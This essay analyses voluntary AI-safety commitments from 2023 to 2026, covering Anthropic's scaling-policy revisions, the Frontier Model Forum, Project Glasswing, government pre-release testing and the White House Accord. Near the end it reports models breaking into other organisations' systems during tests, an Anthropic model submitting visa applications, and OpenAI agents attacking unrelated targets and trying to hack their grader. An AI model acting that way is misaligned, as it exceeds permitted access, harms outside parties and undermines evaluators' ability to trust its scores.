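In 2023, while the US Commerce Department was tightening its chip rules, the White House asked AI companies for promises about the models they trained on those chips. Congress had passed no law governing those models. Seven companies agreed to eight commitments that July, and over the next three years they and others wrote longer sets of rules for themselves.

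### The White House and Seoul commitments

The White House negotiated the commitments with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and published them in a three-page document. Eight more companies, including NVIDIA, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the commitments. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack each model to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments concerned public trust and included labelling AI-generated audio and images and reporting what models could and could not do.

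The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so it applied to no existing product when it was signed. A company could also avoid its terms by releasing models slightly weaker than its rivals' best. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Neither version assigned anyone to check whether the companies kept their promises. The companies said they would keep them until regulation on the same issues took effect, and the text set no penalty for breaking them. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could pursue a company whose public promises misled consumers, but the vague wording would make such a case hard to win.

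In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, signed at first, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below the intolerable level.

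The governments left each company to choose its own thresholds, no agency reviewed the results, and signatories faced no penalty for missing the deadline. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework sets out the precautions a company will take if a model can do certain dangerous things. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company's own staff wrote its framework and test the models against it.

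Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a capability threshold for models that could automate AI research. The company worries that such models would speed up progress so much that every other danger would arrive sooner. Its models would cross the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five). They would also cross it if Anthropic observed or expected a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation.

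Doubling the pace means fitting two years of normal progress into one, which is a bigger jump than it sounds because the gains multiply. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would then bring a gain of

$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

rather than 18.

Anthropic then has to test whether a model has crossed the threshold, though it says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will decide this. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet an earlier version of this threshold, but conceded that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". In November it said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

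Once a model crosses the threshold, the company must put certain safeguards in place. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for misbehaviour by employees or models. It will also examine its models for bad tendencies, pursue ambitious security research and publish a Risk Report that at least one disinterested outsider reviews. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter and would probably require controls that even a developer's chief executive would struggle to get around.

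Under these frameworks, the company itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's policy treats the threshold as met "if we determine" that it is. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. The companies' boards can intervene, but none of these frameworks lets a regulator or a rival company overrule the decision.

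### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The earlier versions made these main changes:

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set safety levels, with a pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six |
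| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one security standard covers |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause whatever rivals did, and added Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
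| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Some of the revisions followed lapses. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but it also judged its own lapses harmless and then loosened the rule on timing. Version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the security standard eight days before Anthropic first released a model under that standard.

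The promise to pause was the best-known part of the policy. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of stronger models if safety work fell behind. Anthropic still called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed the commitment. According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

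In the new policy, Anthropic argues in more detail that the total risk depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic therefore promises only what it expects to do regardless of its rivals' actions, and says it will follow its stricter recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI had moved in this direction in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

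Anthropic's conditional commitments are close to the reciprocity that sustained US-Soviet arms control. But the superpowers could count each other's missiles, and AI companies have no agreed way to inspect one another's models, so it's unclear how Anthropic would ever become confident enough for its commitments to apply.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely agree, and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless. The person who led the rewrite replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The essay also accepts that people could easily have believed that Anthropic was "binding ourselves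 to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

The defence is right that the wording allowed the change, because Anthropic had openly kept the power to make it. But the critics are right that others can't rely much on such a promise. A state that leaves the NPT must give three months' notice and explain why, whereas Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February and it took effect the same day.

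The public safety goals introduced with version 3.0 are also looser than the old promise. Anthropic calls them goals rather than hard commitments and grades its own progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, nearly three months early. The Risk Reports contain more that readers can dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight numbered claims about the danger from misaligned models and includes a review of the argument by Claude, the model family being assessed.

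On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The old promise covered training as well as release. Still, the announcement is evidence that a company can hold back products without a standing promise to do so, though the public has no assurance about how long the pause will last.

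### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum works mainly on the most serious risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board with one executive from each of the six companies, most of them from policy departments. In *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, Meserole counts safety practices, research funding and information-sharing as the Forum's main achievements.

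The Forum's operating revenue rose from $2 million in its 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, enough to pay for only a small staff. By comparison, the IAEA spends well over $100 million a year on safeguards.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Membership* also requires it to publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for reducing them, support outside research and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The company's safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release, but the Forum does not say when they should.

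In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with the models, and newly discovered dangerous abilities. Sharing helps because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. Without an agreement, a company might keep such a flaw to itself, and rivals that exchange confidential information also have to worry about competition law. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards, but it gave no figures. The Forum also planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership.

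In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information-sharing, which is ongoing and based on relationships, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a government body after an event that meets set criteria. The Forum's agreement is voluntary and covers only information-sharing.

Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published by the end of July 2026, many of them about how to write and apply safety frameworks. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that paid for a 322-question test of whether models can help solve practical problems in virus research. But the Forum cannot inspect a member's models, order a delay or impose a fine, and it cannot set rules for developers that never joined, such as xAI and the Chinese companies.

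### How well companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They scored all 16 signatories on these indicators, using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

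The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other ten companies. This does not show that membership improved their conduct, since the Forum admits only companies that already have safety programmes.

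Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9, but the individual scores it reports average 17.) Eleven companies scored zero, though some of them developed few models and had little to protect. The highest average, 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated content, is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a body through which they could share information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned a point for sharing information with the government.

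A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have had good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. A point does not show that the pledge changed a company's behavior, since the company might have done the same without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show they had been fulfilled and require companies to report on their progress, for example after six months.

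In late 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can be disastrous. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from each of the others would still have scored only 52 per cent. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would tolerate or said what capabilities would make them pause. These standards are demanding for a young industry, since engineers have decades of data on how often valves fail and nothing comparable for AI models. But companies could have set a rule on pausing without such data, and they had promised something close to it in Seoul.

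### Speed, expertise and independent checks

Companies can adopt voluntary rules faster than governments can put laws into effect. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but the act's duties for developers of general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. By then, companies had been testing models against their own thresholds for almost two years. Companies can also correct a bad test in weeks, and they know more than most officials about how their models fail.

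The other main defence of voluntary rules is that they prepare the way for law. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary rules let companies try different approaches and keep their practices consistent across countries. Legislators can then copy what works, and some laws now require large developers to publish safety frameworks. But Wang and colleagues also warn that a public pledge can give the illusion of action when nothing has changed, which could make a law seem less urgent.

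Companies' speed and expertise do not provide an independent check. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examines 20 technical ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while they are in use, and how well each would work under four kinds of governance. Only one, making a model's written reasoning visible, would be a main tool under industry self-regulation, compared with five under an international agreement, seven under national regulation and ten where cloud platforms set the conditions. Companies make this reasoning visible in different ways, and Ansari thinks they could agree on a common practice more easily than a law could impose one.

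Three of the 20 could not work under self-regulation. They use special hardware or cryptographic proofs to show which model a company is really running, and each needs a trusted outsider to vouch for the proof. Companies that set the standards and must also meet them cannot be that outsider. Ansari points out that this follows partly from the definition of self-regulation, which excludes industry bodies with independent auditors or accredited laboratories. The ratings are also one researcher's judgement. The paper therefore shows that companies' own assurances cannot replace an independent checker, but not that companies are unable to create one.

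*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, sets out what would make an evaluator independent. It is addressed to companies whose leaders had called for outside evaluators to work inside them. Under its conditions, no frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its pay depend on its findings, and the evaluator should have full control over what it writes. Anthropic's requirement of a "disinterested" reviewer has a similar aim, although the company selects the reviewer, subject to approval by its own trust.

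*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan a standards body that would certify auditors, though its enforcement powers remain undecided. In its own policy, Anthropic recommends going further, by having third parties decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough.

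## The AI industry agreements of 2026

Before 2026, a company's safety framework covered only its own models. Then models became good enough at breaking into computer systems that the owners of those systems, and the US government, wanted to help decide who could use the models. Anthropic made the first arrangement of the year on its own. Later ones included more developers and, increasingly, the White House.

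### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. The company said it would not make the model generally available. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use Mythos to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source software.

Anthropic had not trained Mythos to hack. Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) attributes the ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Nobody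 was defending the simulated network, so a real one would probably be harder to break into.

A flaw is useful to attackers until the software's maker fixes it, and a model that finds flaws quickly helps whichever side gets it first. Anthropic therefore started with companies whose software many others depend on. The twelve launch partners, all based in the US, were Anthropic itself, makers of widely used software and cloud services (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations access, and IBM joined in May. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using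 the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Roughly 200 organisations had access by the summer, but Anthropic had named only the launch partners. IBM had announced its own membership. Anthropic alone decided who got access. Its terms of service already barred companies controlled from China or Russia, so Huawei and Kaspersky could not use the model to check their products. Independent researchers who are paid for each valid flaw they report in other companies' software could not use it either.

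By Ruggie's test, the hand-picked list was not a general rule, because an organisation left off it could not tell what it would have to do to join. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer less restricted versions of their public models to security professionals who pass vetting, and in principle anyone in that profession can apply. The list did let Anthropic move quickly and prioritise the most widely used software, and wider access would have increased the chance of a leak.

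Within weeks of Mythos's launch to a small group, reports emerged that unauthorised users had gained access to it and other Anthropic models, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. The case for restricted access depends on keeping attackers out. Smuggling export-controlled chips requires moving a physical object across a border, whereas using a model may require only a working login.

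### What the head start achieved

Software flaws are unusually well documented in public records. When a company discloses one, an international database records the date, the affected product, the severity and usually who found it. Separate catalogues list the flaws that attackers have used. Mosk used these records to compare 13 organisations in Glasswing (the launch partners and IBM) with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not get the model.

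Until early 2026, both the Glasswing and Chinese firms disclosed flaws at close to their 2025 average rates. In March, when the launch partners were already using Mythos, disclosures by the Glasswing firms nearly doubled, and by June they had passed four times their 2025 average. The Chinese firms showed no comparable rise. Mosk estimates that access more than doubled the partners' disclosures relative to the comparison group, adding about 36 a month for each firm. The increase was not limited to trivial flaws, since the partners disclosed about 150 per cent more high-impact ones. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

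Independent researchers who had previously worked only on the partners' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They were no less likely to be active in a given month. Some of the benefit therefore reached companies outside the programme, because researchers who could no longer compete with Mythos turned to code it had not been used on.

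The evidence on attacks is harder to read. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the partners' disclosed flaws within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, or about two thirds. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, and a share also falls when the total grows:

$$\frac{14}{1000} = 1.4\ \text{per cent} \qquad \frac{14}{2800} = 0.5\ \text{per cent}$$

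In this invented example, companies disclose 2.8 times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same 14. The share exploited drops by the full 0.9 points, although no user is safer. Mosk's results count against the fear that the new disclosures would give attackers a list of targets. They are weaker evidence for the paper's more hopeful reading, that defenders fixed flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used. Over a few months, it is hard to tell whether those fixes prevented attacks or the share fell only because companies disclosed more flaws.

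The comparison has other limits, most of which Mosk acknowledges. Anthropic picked the partners, and large American software companies may have been about to step up their security work anyway. The Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, though Mosk found no sign that they began hiding flaws at the time of the launch. A check against large firms outside China gave similar results on attacks, but it had to stop in May because the June expansion gave access to organisations that Anthropic did not name. Fixes also protect only the users who install them.

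Mosk compares Glasswing to an export control because it allocated a strategic technology along geopolitical lines and left the excluded countries' software less secure by comparison. But the US Commerce Department can be sued, lobbied and overruled by Congress, while Anthropic answered to its own board and investors, even though users everywhere run the partners' software and had a stake in its choices.

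### Government review before release

The US government was already testing some models by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to give a Commerce Department institute access to new models before and after release. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A blog post, *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (2026), reports that the department reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, covering cybersecurity and biological weapons.

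The post calls the centre a "federal gatekeeper", which overstates its role, since testing a model does not give it the power to stop the model's release. Its results are still useful because the centre is independent of the developers. In one of its tests, models must turn known flaws into working attacks. Mythos scored 57.2 and OpenAI's best public model 40.7, according to Mosk. Companies might want such testing because, according to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can replicate.

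On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

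The order also required officials to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer can then choose those partners together, as they would for a programme like Glasswing. Under a separate clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

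Officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and other companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it, according to Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan only a handful of companies were in the room. Reports suggest the framework covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights to itself), state of the art and a risk to national security. The same person said nobody had clearly defined the last two terms.

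During the review, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model. That could close a gap in many earlier proposals, which covered public releases but not companies' internal use of unreleased models. Models with openly published weights appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers avoid a month's delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has examined. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though their developers would have been very unlikely to volunteer them for an NSA review.

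Critics with very different politics object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stricter rules, said a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work publicly.

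Classifying the tests is reasonable because a detailed description of how to measure hacking ability could help somebody build a better hacking model. That reason applies less clearly to the definitions, the list of trusted partners or the length of the review. Withholding those details counts against the scheme's legitimacy by Buchanan and Keohane's standard.

The scheme formally places almost no obligation on anyone, but developers had reason to doubt how voluntary it was, because the Commerce Department restricted all access to two of Anthropic's models ten days after the order. A company deciding whether to submit its next model would presumably remember this, regardless of what the order ruled out.

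### The White House Accord

Over the summer Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Some company leaders called for AI development to slow down. On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House and afterwards published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on his social media site. The document, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has one page of text and one of signatures. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

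Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for NVIDIA. Trump also signed. xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 commitments and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was among the executives who met Trump that day, according to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). NVIDIA and xAI signed but are not in the Forum. The list of signatories therefore matches neither the membership of an existing industry body nor an obvious measure of who builds the most capable models.

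The accord calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. In the first, a company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. This covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the company should make sure that its models do not break into systems "in unintended ways". In the second, an internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that problems get fixed. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls, the internal team and the outside assessor, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

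Companies already use much the same structure for their financial accounts, but with safeguards that the accord lacks. A financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting standards that others wrote, and in most countries can be held legally liable for careless work. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as the company intended. A developer's controls could therefore pass even if it tests for only a few dangers, as long as it does so reliably.

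The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which could fill this gap if the standards are demanding and the auditors apply them. They also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law, but committed to the steps regardless. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had promised to, and the safety frameworks had covered much of the first layer since 2023. The bigger change was having outside auditors and boards oversee those controls at all six companies.

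*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions fit the text, which allows for future regulation but does not require anyone to work towards it.

### The task force and its deadlines

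On 4 October Trump announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, would lead it. Clayton is the chair, and Ferguson is one of three vice chairs. Other members include the vice president and the secretaries of defence and the Treasury. The task force must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

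The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120 days, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The deadline is therefore about 12 February 2027. The task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on threats to infrastructure, biological dangers and how to keep models under control. Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord. One of the vice chairs will set up a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

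The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, but its leaders still spoke like regulators. Their first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. They warned all AI companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but did not announce a penalty.

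The September text had no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which had come out of a meeting between the task force and the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

| Date | Promise |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
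| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet and review compliance |

The order of these dates is awkward because each company must hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards the auditor will check are due. The board committee should meet by the day those standards are due, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing, so the first committee meetings may happen without an outside report. The companies have also promised only to "aim" for those meetings.

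The sequence suits the task force, because its report is due less than two weeks after the last deadline. By then it will know whether the six companies have kept their five simple promises. If one of them has not even hired an auditor, officials who favour legislation will have a stronger case for it.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Unlike a constitution, it does not set out who holds which powers, and it lacks the means of settling disputes about them that constitutions usually provide. A president's signature does not make a voluntary document law, because an American president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies.

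The accord therefore scores very low on obligation, as Abbott and colleagues define it, and its wording is soft even for a pledge. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post says the document "urges" and "asks" companies to act. The 2023 commitments had the same weakness, but they named practices such as red-teaming and rewards for reporting flaws. Outsiders could check those, as Wang and colleagues did.

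The commitments became more precise in December, but no more legally binding. From 1 January 2027, people can say that a company without an auditor is breaking the accord. In October they could not, because the company might have been about to hire one. This makes the moral obligation more useful, because people can only blame a company for breaking a promise if they can tell that it has. How much they can tell will depend on the companies, which have to announce a roadmap but can form an internal team and write internal standards without showing either to anyone.

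Delegation is split in an unusual way between an outside auditor and a task force. The auditor will interpret part of the accord, but the company hires and presumably pays it. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord gives it no power to delay a model. The task force can ask questions and may receive information through its reporting system that the public lacks, but it has no published authority to rule that a company is in breach.

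The Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive promises might lead to a real penalty, since a false statement about having hired an auditor would be easier to prove than a breach of the vague pledges of 2023. As a member of the task force, Ferguson, the head of the agency, knows exactly what the companies promised. But he also helped negotiate the arrangement for a president who praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", so the commission would have political reasons not to embarrass them.

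A company could leave the accord without breaking any law, but leaving could be expensive because all six companies have business that depends on the administration's goodwill. NVIDIA needs licences to sell its best chips to China, and the Commerce Department has already restricted two of Anthropic's models. These pressures probably do more than the accord's moral force to keep companies in it. They also depend on what the administration wants, and it could as easily use them to make a company release a model as to make it withhold one.

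### How far industry leads

The companies organised the accord with the Trump administration. Trump convened the meeting and published the text, and his officials announced the deadlines. The administration had reason to want an agreement before the elections, because voters were worried about rogue AI agents and the spread of data centres. "Industry-led" describes the accord's contents better than its origins, because each company designs its own controls, staffs the team that checks them and hires the outside auditor.

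It is hard to say whether Trump or the companies got more from the bargain. On the day of the signing, he promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", which most of the companies could welcome. In return he got signatures from rivals who had been publicly arguing about whether to slow down, including Amodei, whom his supporters disliked. Buchanan and Keohane's warning about consent under pressure applies only in part, because Microsoft and Amazon stayed out without visible punishment, which suggests the others could have refused too.

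The most favourable view among policy analysts comes from the libertarian Cato Institute. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord tries to balance regulation against the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. That is a fair point about a young field, because a law that required today's tests could keep companies using them after better ones existed.

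Just Security, a law and policy journal, had published the opposing case in April, before the accord existed. Its article argued that Anthropic had made a reasonable choice with Glasswing, but that no regulator could have required it and the next company to build such a model might choose differently. "Relief is not the same as security," as the article put it. It proposed giving regulators the power to test a model before its general release and to withhold it if the risk was unacceptable, much as bank supervisors run stress tests.

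The article claimed that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos, but in June the Commerce Department found that it could use export law to restrict access to the model. The rest of the argument has held up well and also applies to the accord. Six companies have promised to check their controls, but each still decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

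Londono and Just Security disagree mainly about what would have happened without the accord, and less about its text. If Congress was not going to pass a law in 2026 anyway, the accord adds auditors without displacing a law. But if public pressure after the summer's incidents could have produced one, the accord may have relieved that pressure while requiring little of the companies. The clause about future legislation supports the first reading, and Trump's promise not to restrict AI supports the second. The task force's February report should help show which is right.

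### The agreements on the four measures

Anthropic was Glasswing's only rule-maker, so *N* was 1, the same as for the chip controls. It decided who could use Mythos. The roughly 200 organisations it admitted were rule-takers, and so, less formally, were all those it turned away. The affected parties included anyone whose computer runs the partners' software. Anthropic could bind its partners through contracts and cut off their access, but nothing bound Anthropic to continue the programme or keep the model restricted. It had no mandate from anyone outside the company, and its claim to legitimacy rests on results, which look good for finding flaws but uncertain for preventing attacks.

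The accord has seven parties who shape its rules, the six companies and the US government, and the companies are also the ones who must follow them. With equal shares *N* would be 7, but the government convened the others and runs the body that follows up. If it holds half the power and the six companies divide the rest equally, then

$$N = \frac{1}{\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + 6\left(\frac{1}{12}\right)^2} \approx 3.4$$

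The figure of one half is a guess, and the answer also depends on the decision. Seven parties may have a say over the deadlines, but Google alone decides how to monitor a Google model.

The accord is less binding than any of the treaties or the chip controls. It has no legal force, it does not yet have standards, and a company can leave without notice or explanation. It is somewhat stronger than the pledges of 2023 because it includes dates and outside auditors.

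An elected president signed the accord, which gives it a democratic link that Glasswing never had, and its text is public, unlike that of the June framework. But neither Congress nor any foreign government voted on it, although people worldwide use the six companies' products. Its claim to legitimacy will have to rest mainly on results, the first of which are not due until 31 December.

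## Agreements to slow down and competition law

The White House Accord commits six companies to controls and audits, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI. Many people who work for AI companies want such a limit to be possible. The US and the Soviet Union could agree to limit missiles because no court had power over their agreement, but competing companies risk a lawsuit under competition law if they agree to hold back their products.

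### The call for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, because "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

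On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

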